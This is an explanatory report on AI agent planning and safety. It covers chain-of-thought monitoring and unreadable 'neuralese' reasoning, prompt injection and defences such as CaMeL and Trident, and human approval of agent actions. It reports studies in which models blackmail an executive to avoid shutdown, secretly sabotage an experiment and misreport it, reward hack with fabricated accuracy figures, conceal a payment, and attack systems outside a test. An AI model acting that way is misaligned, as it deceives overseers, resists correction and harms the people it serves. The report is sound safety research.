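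A fixed number of loops still limits each pass. *Recurrent Looped Transformer* (Zhang, 2026) proposes removing that limit by passing the network's internal state directly from one token to the next. If the part of the network that does this has 20 layers, a calculation can run through 20,000 layers over 1,000 tokens without passing through a written word. The argument that long plans must appear in the text would then no longer hold. The design has not yet been shown to improve reasoning.

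#### The dispute

Safety researchers call reasoning that people cannot read "neuralese", and many feared that Astra was a step towards it. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research wrote that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date", as Hashim (2026) reports in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the depth of Astra's computation is "within a factor of two of GPT-4", a 2023 model that could do little in one step.

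How reassuring this is depends on the task. If every step needs the result of the one before, twice the depth allows about twice as many steps, so a long plan would still have to be worked out in the text. But some tasks allow shortcuts. A network could in theory work through 256 moves of the cup game in eight rounds, and 65,536 in 16, by repeatedly combining moves in pairs. So we cannot tell from depth alone how much Astra can work out without writing it down.

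Many critics worried less about Astra than about what would follow. In *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step* (Kahn, 2026), several experts said that other companies would copy the technique and take it further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that OpenAI seemed to be violating one of the industry's few red lines. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network pointed out that reading traces was one of the few ways investigators could reconstruct the July incident in which OpenAI's models attacked the company Hugging Face.

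Pachocki expects monitoring to get harder anyway, "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes", and says that OpenAI is working to strengthen it. Pachocki was blunter in *An Alien Mind* (2026), an essay published three days after the release: "our ability to rely on [chain-of-thought] monitoring is progressively diminishing". Both sides therefore expect monitoring to get harder, but they disagree about how much of this is avoidable.

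The 2025 position paper asked developers to publish monitorability results and suggested that they document any decision to use an architecture whose reasoning people cannot monitor. Pachocki co-wrote the paper, as Constantin (2026) notes in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, and Greenblatt and Daniel Kokotajlo, another prominent critic of Astra's design, also signed it. OpenAI published Astra's lower monitorability results, but the public first learned about recurrent depth from a leak. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes four indicators that developers should report and finds that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each leave some out.

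### What is driving the decline

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (10 November 2026) measures monitorability indirectly, by testing how well a model reasons without writing anything and how well it can control what its trace contains. Unwritten reasoning improved as base models got better at predicting text, and some architectural changes improved it further. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase control over the trace. OpenAI concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

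On these findings, Pachocki is right that the problem does not depend on recurrent depth, since better pretraining alone makes written reasoning less necessary, but the critics are also right that a developer's choice of architecture can make the problem worse. The reinforcement learning result makes the earlier good news less reassuring, because a training run can give the model more control over its written reasoning without changing today's monitorability scores.

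Neither measure captures monitorability directly, because a model that can solve a problem silently may still write out its reasoning, and one that can change its trace on request may never do so unasked. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) describes the link between greater control and lower monitorability as an open question.

Developers can also make traces less reliable by rewarding them directly. If training penalises suspicious-looking reasoning, the model may learn to write acceptable reasoning without changing its behaviour. OpenAI discovered that it had accidentally graded traces this way while training some models, and concluded that the effect on monitorability was probably small. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* largely accepts this, and estimates that OpenAI's evidence removes about 80% of the concern the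 incident would otherwise have caused.

The strongest outside evidence of a wider trend comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models before release. In May 2026, its *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues) warned that several things oversight depends on were likely to weaken. On 2 December, its *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of the properties monitorability depends on are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

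One of its tests measures the hardest mathematics problems a model can solve without written working. The Chinese news article *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026) reports that Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about six minutes for the best earlier model in the test. Both times are estimates of the problems' difficulty. When AISI first tested Astra in September, it warned that the model might have seen some of the problems during training.

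Even if the true figure is half as large, the result weakens the argument from necessity for everyday tasks. A person can work out in a minute or two that the Monday trip costs $330 extra and the Tuesday trip $270. A model that can do 40 minutes of competition mathematics without writing out its reasoning probably does not need a trace for this, so any reasoning it writes about the trip reflects habit. This conclusion does not extend to a month-long research project. Skill at mathematics also may not carry over to planning with tools, where the agent has to respond to results it could not have known at the start.

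### Training traces to be more informative

If habit increasingly determines what models write, developers may have to train the habit. Anwar and colleagues reward a model when its trace helps to predict its answer. For each question the model writes several traces with answers. The program then checks how probable each answer is after its own trace and after the others:

reward = [log P(answer | its own trace) − log (average of P(answer | each trace))] / length of the answer

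The average covers all the traces written for the question, including the one that led to the answer. Suppose the agent writes four traces about the trip and one of them leads to the answer "Tuesday". If "Tuesday" has a probability of 0.9 after that trace and 0.1 after each of the others, the average is 0.3 and the top line of the formula is log(0.9/0.3) ≈ 1.10. If "Tuesday" is equally probable after all four, the traces contain no information about the choice and the reward is zero.

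Two additions keep the model from exploiting this. The program caps the reward for traces that are already informative, so training focuses on the least informative ones. It also penalises changes to the answer that follows from a given trace, which discourages the model from inventing a private code. No monitor takes part in the training, so the model does not learn to satisfy a particular one. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) includes a version that does use another model's judgements as the reward.

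Anwar and colleagues first tried to repair traces that other training had damaged. Developers often train models to reason more briefly because reasoning costs money. After 200 steps of such training, the score for GPT-OSS-120B's traces on science questions fell from 3.79 to 3.48 on a four-point scale of completeness and clarity. The new training recovered 56% of the loss and kept 80% of the reduction in length. On AIME mathematics problems, it recovered only 24% of the loss.

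The effect was larger on the programming model with misleading traces.

| Version of the model | Correct programs | Programs that cheat | Cheating flagged | False alarms | g-mean² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new training | 11.2% | 86.3% | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.01 |
| After the full method | 48.6% | 26.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% | 0.36 |
| After training without the penalty | 20.7% | 10.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% | 0.44 |

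The last column follows from the two before it. The version without the penalty has the highest g-mean², but it raises five times as many false alarms as the full method and writes fewer than half as many correct programs. A developer who chose by this score alone would pick the wrong model. Even with the full method, the monitor misses more than 60% of the remaining cheating.

Behaviour improved mostly because the model changed its plan. It wrote different reasoning that led to correct programs, rather than continuing to cheat and admitting it. This is better for the user than a confession, but it means the training changes the model's plans as well as revealing them.

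The method also helped models with undamaged traces. On three sets of harmful requests, a monitor predicted from partial traces whether a 7-billion-parameter model would answer safely. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the true positive and true negative rates, rose by 5 to 11 percentage points, while the traces became slightly shorter. Rewarding length alone lowered the monitor's accuracy on all three sets, so longer traces help only when the extra text is relevant.

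There is less evidence that the traces had more influence on the answers. The share of undamaged GPT-OSS-120B traces with a consequential passage rose from 41.9% to at most 45.5%, and the margins of error overlap widely. On the harmful requests, the traces' measured influence did not increase. The monitor did better there because fewer partial traces contained a plan to comply that the model then abandoned.

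*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* proves that a trace must share information with the output for monitoring to work, but that this is not enough, because a monitor may still fail to extract or use the information. Anwar and colleagues tested single answers, not agents that make dozens of tool calls. To apply their method to the traveller's agent, the program would have to compare many alternative continuations at each step, which quickly takes a lot of computation. It is also not known whether the gains would survive further training, or hold in a model that can do as much as Astra can without writing out its reasoning.

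## How planning ability changes the risk of harm

An agent's planning ability can lead to harm in three ways. Someone may use the agent to cause harm. For example, a stalker who has broken into the traveller's account could ask it where and when the traveller will be staying. The agent may also reach its user's goal by means the user would reject, such as falsely claiming a bereavement discount to keep the trip within $300. Or it may pursue a goal nobody gave it, such as hiding a booking error so that the traveller does not replace the agent.

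### Misuse through planned sequences

A chat model can explain to a criminal how to do something, but the criminal still has to do it. An agent that plans can divide the task into steps, carry them out and decide what to try next, so the criminal needs less skill and time.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a campaign that the company detected in September 2025, in which a Chinese state-sponsored group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. The group had built a harness around Claude Code and ordinary security software. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved each move to a more serious stage. In one example, the agent worked for one to four hours, and an operator then spent two to ten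 minutes reviewing the results and approving the next stage.

Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful intrusions. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made things up, such as login details that did not work, so the operators had to check its claims. A plan built on an invented result fails at a later step, so unreliability limits long attacks as well as useful work. This limit weakens as models make fewer errors per step. The estimate of 80% to 90% is uncertain because Anthropic could see only what the group did with Claude.

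#### Why single steps look harmless

The group's harness gave separate subagents small technical tasks that looked legitimate on their own. The operators also claimed to work for security companies that were testing their clients' defences. Real testers take many of the same steps in much the same order, but they have permission, which is not visible in any of the steps.

An observer who sees only one step of a project can have much less evidence of an attack than one who sees the whole sequence. Suppose one project in 10,000 is an attack, and each step is twice as common in attacks as in honest work. A subagent that sees only its own step should put the chance of an attack at about 1 in 5,000. If the steps count as independent evidence, seeing 14 of them multiplies the odds by 2¹⁴ = 16,384 and raises the chance to about 62%. But if honest testers take these steps as often as attackers do,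 even the whole sequence doesn't help an observer tell them apart.

A model can also have the whole sequence of events in its context and fail to act on it. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.5 worked as an assistant on the laptop of a fictional founder who was closing a startup. At the founder's request, it told 11 investors how much money was left to distribute. It then read records showing a $35,000 payment to the founder, and a lawyer's instruction not to send investors any figure without her approval. It still wrote one investor a friendly explanation that left out the payment, and replaced the payment in the accounts with a generic reserve. It refused only when the founder asked it to rewrite the board minutes.

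Answering an investor and tidying a spreadsheet are normal office tasks, but in this case they together concealed a payment. In another run, GPT-5.5 recognised the problem and refused to send the first notice, so it could connect the facts but did not do so reliably.

#### A higher level of ability

The attackers of 2025 relied mainly on existing tools. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level of cybersecurity ability, at which its safety framework requires safeguards even for use inside the company. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. Working without that guidance depends largely on the ability to plan.

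The threshold describes what the model can do, but the likelihood of misuse also depends on safeguards. OpenAI trained Astra to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals, and added protections to the service. Defenders can use the same abilities to find flaws before attackers do. Anthropic's investigators also used Claude to analyse the data from the 2025 campaign. Neither company has measured whether attackers or defenders gain more.

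### Reaching an assigned goal by unacceptable means

Planning is a search for steps that lead to a goal. An agent that searches better finds more ways to reach the goal, including some that the user would have forbidden if they had thought of them. When the goal is to pass a test or get a high score, one of these ways is reward hacking, in which the agent exploits a flaw in the test or scoring instead of doing the work.

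In *Demonstrating Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2025), Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies risky AI behaviour, asked models to beat a very strong chess program. The models had access to the computer running the game. Reasoning models such as o1-preview and DeepSeek-R1 often tried to cheat without any prompting, for example by rewriting the file that recorded the position. The chat models GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to cheat only after the researchers told them that normal play would not work.

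The chat models would therefore cheat, but they did not determine on their own that cheating was the only promising route. The result is limited evidence about ordinary work, because an honest win was practically impossible and the instruction to win did not mention fair play.

#### Shortcuts in longer tasks

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on tasks they could complete honestly, such as processing data or using logs to find the cause of a fault. One program recomputed the correct results, and another searched the record of each run for shortcuts. In one task, the agent had to prepare data, train a small model and report its accuracy. DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the script that checked submissions and saw that the script never opened the trained model. It then submitted an empty file in place of the model, along with made-up accuracy figures.

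Thaman also made harder versions of the tasks, with more data and tighter limits but the same opportunities to cheat.

| Model | Runs with a shortcut, standard tasks | Runs with a shortcut, harder tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| o1 | 6.8% | 12.4% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

DeepSeek-V3 and R1-Zero share the same base model, so reinforcement learning on final answers is a likely cause of the gap between them. However, V3 also received the usual training on example replies, which R1-Zero skipped, and that training may have discouraged V3 from cheating. Claude Opus 4.5 is a strong planner and took no shortcuts on the standard tasks, so planning ability alone does not lead to cheating. Training can curb cheating, at least when the task is manageable without it.

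Longer tasks made shortcuts more common. When Thaman joined tasks into chains, the rate of shortcuts rose sharply at the fifth step, the first whose result the agent could not check. Successful honest solutions took a median of 23 tool calls in the harder versions and 12 in the standard ones. A shortcut saves more work when the honest route is longer, so low rates on short tests may not carry over to long jobs.

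Removing opportunities to cheat, through stricter checks and less access to files, cut the average rate of cheating from 6.5% to 0.8%. The share of tasks solved hardly changed (83.2% before and 82.8% after), so the agents had mostly been capable of solving the tasks honestly.

*BAITBENCH* (2026) planted shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and found reward hacking in 57.1% of runs by seven leading agents. Instructions that stressed valid results lowered the rate by only 6.2 percentage points, and the agents often submitted results they had recognised as invalid. The tasks and the opportunities to cheat were different from those in Thaman's tests, so the far higher rate does not mean that newer agents are worse. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns against pooling such rates for this reason.

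*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) conjectures that outcome rewards can teach a model to take shortcuts for the same reason they can teach it to answer when it should decline. A shortcut that works one time in ten gets an average reward of 0.1, while an honest admission of failure gets zero.

#### Outside the test

Agents can also act on real systems to reach a goal. In 2026, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic went beyond their assigned tests and affected real organisations. Examples include the four incidents covered in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) and nine of 43 runs of a British government test covered in its *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blames weak operational security and two faults in its models: motivated reasoning, and a willingness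 to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. Both faults affect how a model pursues an assigned goal, and neither requires the model to have goals of its own.

### Goals that nobody assigned

The main theoretical reason to expect agents to pursue goals nobody assigned them is the instrumental argument, which the computer scientist Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed. Continuing to run, keeping its access and having more resources would help an agent achieve almost any goal, so an agent that plans well enough may seek them as steps towards whatever goal it has.

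Suppose an agent will finish its job with probability s if it keeps running, and there is a probability q that someone stops it first. Its chance of success is

(1 − q) × s.

Suppose an agent completes its task with probability s if nobody stops it, and there is a probability q that someone will stop it before it finishes. Its chance of success is then s × (1 − q). If it can prevent anyone from stopping it, the chance rises to s, a gain of q × s. With s = 90% and q = 20%, the chance of success rises from 72% to 90%, whether or not the agent wants to survive.

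How much an agent gains by resisting interruption depends on how long its job takes. If there is a 0.1% chance of interruption each hour, a two-hour job has a 0.2% chance of being interrupted and a 1,000-hour job has a 63% chance. The traveller's agent finishes in a few minutes, so it has almost nothing to gain by resisting.

Planning ability lets the agent foresee the interruption and find a way to prevent it. The argument also depends on the agent choosing plans by their effect on its goal and having no other value that outweighs the gain. Critics doubt that language models work this way, because the models first learn to continue human text and then learn many habits unrelated to maximising a goal. A model trained to accept human control could also assign a penalty larger than q × s to interfering with that control.

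#### The blackmail experiments

Anthropic tested for such behaviour in *Agentic Misalignment* (2025). In the best-known scenario, a model managed a fictional company's email. The messages revealed that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that afternoon. Many models threatened to expose the affair unless the executive cancelled the shutdown. Claude Opus 4 did so in 96% of runs, the chat model GPT-4.1 in 80% and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

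GPT-4.1 and R1 had similar rates, which suggests that this behaviour does not depend on reasoning training. The plan was short, and the emails contained all the information it required.

The main objection to the experiment was also that the scenario was contrived. It placed a secret next to a deadline and gave the model few ways other than blackmail to keep its position, whereas a real inbox contains thousands of irrelevant messages. The models sometimes noticed that the set-up was artificial, but this did not make them behave worse. Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 55.1% of runs when it wrote that the situation seemed real, compared with 6.5% when it wrote that it was probably in a test.

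Anthropic later studied the cause in *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026), which concludes that Claude 4's safety training consisted almost entirely of chats without tools. In an unfamiliar agent scenario, the model fell back on what it had learned from ordinary text, including science fiction about dangerous AI, and continued the scenario as a dramatic story. In a related test about sabotaging research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. Training a model on new stories about well-behaved AI systems reduced the problem, even though none of the stories was specifically about blackmail.

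If this explanation is right, the experiments are weaker evidence for the instrumental argument than they seem, because the models may have been following a familiar plot instead of calculating how to protect a goal. The executive would receive the same email either way, but the remedy is different because better training examples can change how a model predicts an AI will act.

#### Later results

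In the summer of 2026, Lynch and colleagues looked for new failures. In one scenario, an agent at an AI company has objected to an experiment that would remove a model's ability to report on itself, and the project leader has told the agent that the decision is final. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro reasoned that if it cancelled the experiment openly, the team would restart it. It altered an input so that the experiment would run normally but have no effect, then reported that all had gone well. It admitted the change only when the leader asked direct questions.

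Here the model predicted how people would respond to one plan and chose another because people would not notice it. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered secretly in 11 of 20 runs. Kimi K2.6 did so in 1 of 20, and ten other models never did in 200 runs combined. Open interference was more common. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, blocked or changed the experiment without permission in 13 of 20 runs, but told the team.

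The scenario is still artificial, and Lynch and colleagues searched for cases that would produce failures and adjusted the details to particular models. Gemini interfered secretly in 11 of 20 runs, so its true rate could be anywhere from about 34% to 74%. In 12 runs, it wrote that it might be in a test. It interfered secretly in seven of those and in four of the other eight, so suspicion of a test does not clearly explain the behaviour.

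Such behaviour has also occurred outside invented scenarios. After a volunteer who maintains the software library matplotlib rejected an agent's contribution, the agent published a personal attack on the volunteer to get the decision reversed. Its assigned goal was to contribute code, and nobody had asked it to pressure anyone.

### When reasoning improves conduct

Reasoning also lets a model consider a rule before it acts. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI trained o3 and o4-mini to read principles against deception and reason about them before acting. On a broad set of tests, the share of runs in which o3 secretly broke rules or withheld information fell from 13% to 0.4%. Part of this drop may have occurred because the models got better at recognizing tests. The trained models mentioned more often that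 they were being tested, and the researchers found that this awareness reduced secret misconduct.

Kutasov and colleagues found that a model also learns more from examples that include reasons. They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples, very similar to the test situations, in which an AI turned down a chance to misbehave. The model's average rate of misconduct fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained why the AI acted well, the rate fell to about 3%.

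Another set of training examples worked equally well with far less text, although it was very different from the test. In these examples, users described their own ethical dilemmas and the model advised them. This result is encouraging because it suggests that what a model learns about giving advice carries over to its own actions. However, the training examples did not include private reasoning traces, so the study is better evidence for teaching a model the reasons for good conduct than for having it think longer before each action.

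#### Astra and its predecessor

Better planning does not inevitably make agents behave worse. In most of the tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), GPT-6 Astra behaved much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, even though Astra is the better planner.

| Behaviour tested | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get round a safety reviewer's refusal | 5% | 0% |
| Looked for a way round a warning or access limit | 64% | 19% |
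| Attacked an off-limits system during nearly impossible security tasks | 55.4% | 0% |
| Caused a harmful outcome in simulated office work | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| The same, with instructions on when to ask for approval | 8.0% | 3.0% |

These tests are designed to create opportunities to misbehave, so the rates are much higher than in normal use. The office tests are the closest to the traveller's situation. Even with instructions on when to ask, Astra made an unauthorised transaction in 4.3% of the cases that tested for this, compared with 7.4% for Sol.

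OpenAI also tested both models on 54,218 past tasks from its own staff's ordinary work. It cut each conversation off at a certain point and had both models write the next turn with simulated tools. A monitor rated each result from 0 to 4, where level 3 means that a reasonable user would probably not expect the action and would strongly object to it. In one level 3 case, Astra changed a safeguard that prevented unreviewed code from going live, because the user had asked for an emergency release.

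Astra received 34 flags at level 3, or about one in 1,600 tasks, and Sol received 73, or about one in 740. If the true rates were equal, a gap this large would occur less than once in a thousand comparisons. Less serious flags also fell, from 19.46% of tasks with Sol to 13.62% with Astra, although Astra searched for passwords and other credentials more often.

The main reason to doubt this result is that the monitor judged misconduct from the reasoning trace, where Astra is less likely than Sol to write incriminating things. If the monitor was only 47% as likely to catch serious misconduct by Astra as by Sol, the two models' true rates of serious misconduct would be equal. A difference in detection cannot explain the whole pattern, because several other tests are scored on the model's actions. The test also covers only a single turn of each task, so it gives little information about harm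 that builds up over a long plan.

Astra also suspected a test more often, in 9.6% of these tasks compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol.

#### Rules that a model considers and then breaks

The UK AI Security Institute tested Astra on simulated security challenges in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra attacked targets outside the challenge in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled out internet use more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. In a subset of runs chosen as likely to produce such attacks, Astra always discussed in its trace what the task allowed, yet it often attacked outside targets anyway.

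A clear rule therefore made a large difference, but when the rule was unclear, reasoning about it was often not enough. The model may even use its reasoning trace to justify an exception, which fits Anthropic's diagnosis of motivated reasoning. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, which it was, and the institute does not yet know how much this affected Astra's actions.

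Apollo Research also tested Astra on a task that involved labelling data about the welfare of AI models. Astra falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol did so in 36 of 100. When the instructions explained the harm that false labels would cause, Astra falsified none in 20,000 runs, where the earlier rate would have produced about 34. But at the highest effort, 50.6% of Astra's samples included a statement that the model might be in a test. Apollo concludes that low rates of misconduct are not substantial evidence about the model's alignment.

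### How large the risk is now

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that misalignment in the company's models is unlikely to cause catastrophic harm. Among other reasons, it says that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, that the misconduct Anthropic knows about would do little harm, and that severe undiscovered misconduct is very unlikely. The argument therefore draws on both the models' abilities and their inclinations.

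METR reviewed this argument in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

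The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact it, but made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions during the company's review.

A low estimate of risk that rests on limited capability needs frequent updating. The time horizons METR measures have been growing fast, and Anthropic lists sudden changes in capability among the limitations of its argument. Longer plans also give an agent more opportunities to take a shortcut and more to gain from avoiding interruption. If alignment and safeguards do not improve at a similar pace, the main reason for the low estimate will weaken even if the models' inclinations stay the same.

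## Checking a plan before and while it runs

An agent with an explicit plan is easier to safeguard, because people and ordinary software can read, test and restrict the plan before the agent acts. These checks apply to the actions themselves, so they still work when the reasoning trace leaves out the agent's motives.

### Checking the trip

A program can check the order of the calls in the traveller's plan without running any of them. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, built a checker that takes a plan written as a Python program, maps every path the program could follow, and tests rules on all of them. One rule for the trip might be

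A[¬change_flight U compare_prices]

This means that on every path (A), the agent does not call change_flight until (U) it has called compare_prices. A plan that never compares prices fails too. If the agent is to change the hotel first, another useful rule is

AG(change_hotel → AF change_flight)

Here G means "always" and F means "eventually". Whenever the agent changes the hotel, it must later change the flight, so no branch of the plan can end with only the hotel changed. When a plan breaks a rule, the checker returns the path that breaks it, and the model tries to repair the plan. The checker assumes that a loop might run any number of times, so it sometimes rejects a safe plan. It can verify that the plan calls change_flight, but not that the call will succeed.

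The software has to check the spending limit during the run, because nobody knows the prices until the agent has searched. It also has to keep track of what the agent has already spent. If the limit applied to each call separately, a flight for $290 extra and a room for $250 extra would both pass, although together they add $540. *Trident* (2026), a system for securing agents, handles this with rules that save values from earlier calls. The rules can also restrict how many times the agent uses a tool.

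The harness can set permissions for each tool, letting the four that only read or calculate run freely, requiring approval for the two that change bookings, and refusing everything else. It can also restrict the arguments, for example to this traveller's booking and to dates in the following week. Claude Code's automatic mode sorts actions in a similar way. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the agent can read files and edit those in the project folder without a check, because users can review the edits later. Most other actions go to a separate model that decides whether to block them.

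However, an agent can stay within its permissions and still do more than it was asked. Software practitioners describe agents doing this in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026). The traveller's agent, for example, could move the flight correctly but also upgrade the seat.

Before either booking changes, the harness can pause and show the traveller the exact flight and room and the total of $270. The approval should cover only those details. If the room price rises from $530 to $580 while the traveller is reading, the total becomes $320, so the harness has to cancel the approval and the agent has to look for another option. A revised plan has to pass every check again.

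Models can reliably follow decisions to approve or reject an action. In *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (2026), GPT-6.1-Sol completed 96 of 100 approved actions in a simulated shop and carried out none of the 100 rejected ones.

### Instructions hidden in tool results

Agents read some text written by strangers. In prompt injection, that text contains instructions, and the model follows them as if they came from the user. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) gives the example of a hotel description that includes the words "always book this hotel". The model receives the traveller's request and the hotel description in the same context, and nothing in the model enforces a boundary between them.

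Newer models resist most of these attacks. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra significantly more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test by an outside firm in which attacks on the latest Claude models succeeded 0.09% of the time without extra safeguards, and never with auto mode on. However, the firm had optimised the attacks against an older Claude model, so attacks optimised against the current models might succeed more often.

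Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that this kind of resistance can ever provide a guarantee. They propose designs in which untrusted text cannot trigger a harmful action even if it fools the model. In one, the agent fixes its list of tool calls before reading any untrusted text. If a user asks it to send today's schedule to their boss, the agent commits to reading the calendar and then emailing the boss's address. A malicious calendar entry cannot add a call or change the address, but it can still change the email's contents.

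In 2025, Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented CaMeL, which adds protection for the data that passes between tool calls. Nikolaou and colleagues explain how it works.

1. A privileged model reads the user's request and writes the whole plan as a program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter runs the program. When a step involves untrusted text, a quarantined model, which has no tools, extracts the value that the program needs.
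3. The interpreter labels each value with its source and with who may read it.
4. Before each tool call, a policy checks the labels and allows or refuses the call.

For the trip, the privileged model would write the searches, the comparison and the two changes without seeing any hotel pages. The quarantined model might extract the cancellation terms from a hotel's description. An instruction hidden in that description could make it return false terms, but could not make the agent book a second room. CaMeL therefore guarantees that untrusted text cannot add actions to the plan, but it does not ensure that the text is true, so a hotel that lies about its terms may still get the booking.

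### The price of a fixed plan

*Trident* compares several defences on AgentDojo, which has 97 tasks involving email, banking, travel and workplace chat, and ReplanInject, which has 45 tasks. In 43 of the ReplanInject tasks, part of the plan depends on text the agent has to read, such as an email listing a caterer's requests. FIDES, another defence in the comparison, chooses one step at a time but hides untrusted values from the planner. The table shows results for GPT-4.1 under attack, with every request for approval granted.

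| Defence | AgentDojo: tasks completed | AgentDojo: attacks that succeeded | ReplanInject: tasks completed | ReplanInject: attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.9% | 34.1% | 20.2% | 68.1% |
| CaMeL | 46.4% | 0.0% | 9.8% | 0.0% |
| FIDES | 26.8% | 0.1% | 5.1% | 0.1% |
| FIDES with approvals | 46.0% | 3.1% | 36.6% | 6.5% |
| Trident | 64.0% | 0.1% | 54.2% | 4.1% |

CaMeL stopped every attack, but it completed only 42.3% of AgentDojo's tasks even without attacks, compared with 82.5% for the undefended agent. This drop in completed tasks is harder to justify for a model that already resists the attacks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 withstood all of AgentDojo's attacks without a defence and completed 86.8% of the tasks, compared with 50.8% when it used CaMeL.

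Fixed plans usually perform better than they do on ReplanInject, since Trident's developers built that test around tasks that a fixed plan cannot handle. Some of CaMeL's loss in task performance is also avoidable. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) points out that the planner has to write code for reading a tool's output before it has seen any, so developers need to document the format of every tool's results in advance.

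The remaining failures come from CaMeL's design. Suppose the airline's system returns a notice that only the travel agency that sold the ticket can change it. An agent that plans step by step can read the notice and contact the agency. CaMeL's planner never receives the notice, so the plan fails unless it already contains a branch for this case. But an agent that can act on the notice might also act on a forged one and send the traveller's details to a thief.

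#### Successors

One response is to write many more branches in advance. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents that operate a desktop computer. The planner has no access to the screen, so its plans have to cover whatever might appear there. They averaged 41 tool calls, compared with about five for AgentDojo, and roughly half of the steps were fallbacks that a given run did not use. The system kept up to 57% of the performance of the best ordinary agents.

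An attacker can also exploit a plan's branches. Because the plans included a routine for closing cookie notices, a fake notice inside an advertisement could lead the agent to the attacker's website. The agent was still following its plan, but the attacker had influenced which branch ran.

Trident lets the planner revise its plan but limits what it can learn from untrusted text. A separate model reads the text and answers questions with a fixed set of possible answers, such as whether a room is refundable. These answers and any feedback that an attacker could influence, such as a refused call, use up separate budgets measured in bits. If the budgets are β and σ, an attacker can choose among at most 2^(β+σ) courses of action, or 32 for a total of five bits, with the user's decisions and the models' random choices held fixed. In the experiments behind the table, however, the researchers set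 the budgets so high that they never took effect. A run on AgentDojo with GPT-4.1 also cost about ten times as much as one without a defence.

Replanning also raises the problem of who may change the permissions. In Trident, the model that writes them never receives tool results. Progent, an earlier system, updates its permissions after reading tool results, so an injected instruction can widen the permissions. When the researchers approved every update, attacks on Progent succeeded in 7.0% to 41.8% of ReplanInject runs, depending on the model.

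*Trident* reports that no attack in ReplanInject succeeded when a human reviewed requests. This result assumes that the reviewer rejects every request that shows the attacker's action. FIDES depends even more on such a reviewer. With user approvals and Claude Sonnet 4.5, FIDES completed 75.2% of the ReplanInject tasks, compared with 64.4% for Trident. But in 90% of FIDES's runs, the planner read text derived from untrusted sources, and from then on the user's approval was the only check.

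### What reviewers miss

Human reviewers often approve dangerous actions. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of requests to carry out an action. Most of those actions are probably safe, so the figure alone does not show carelessness. The company therefore had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

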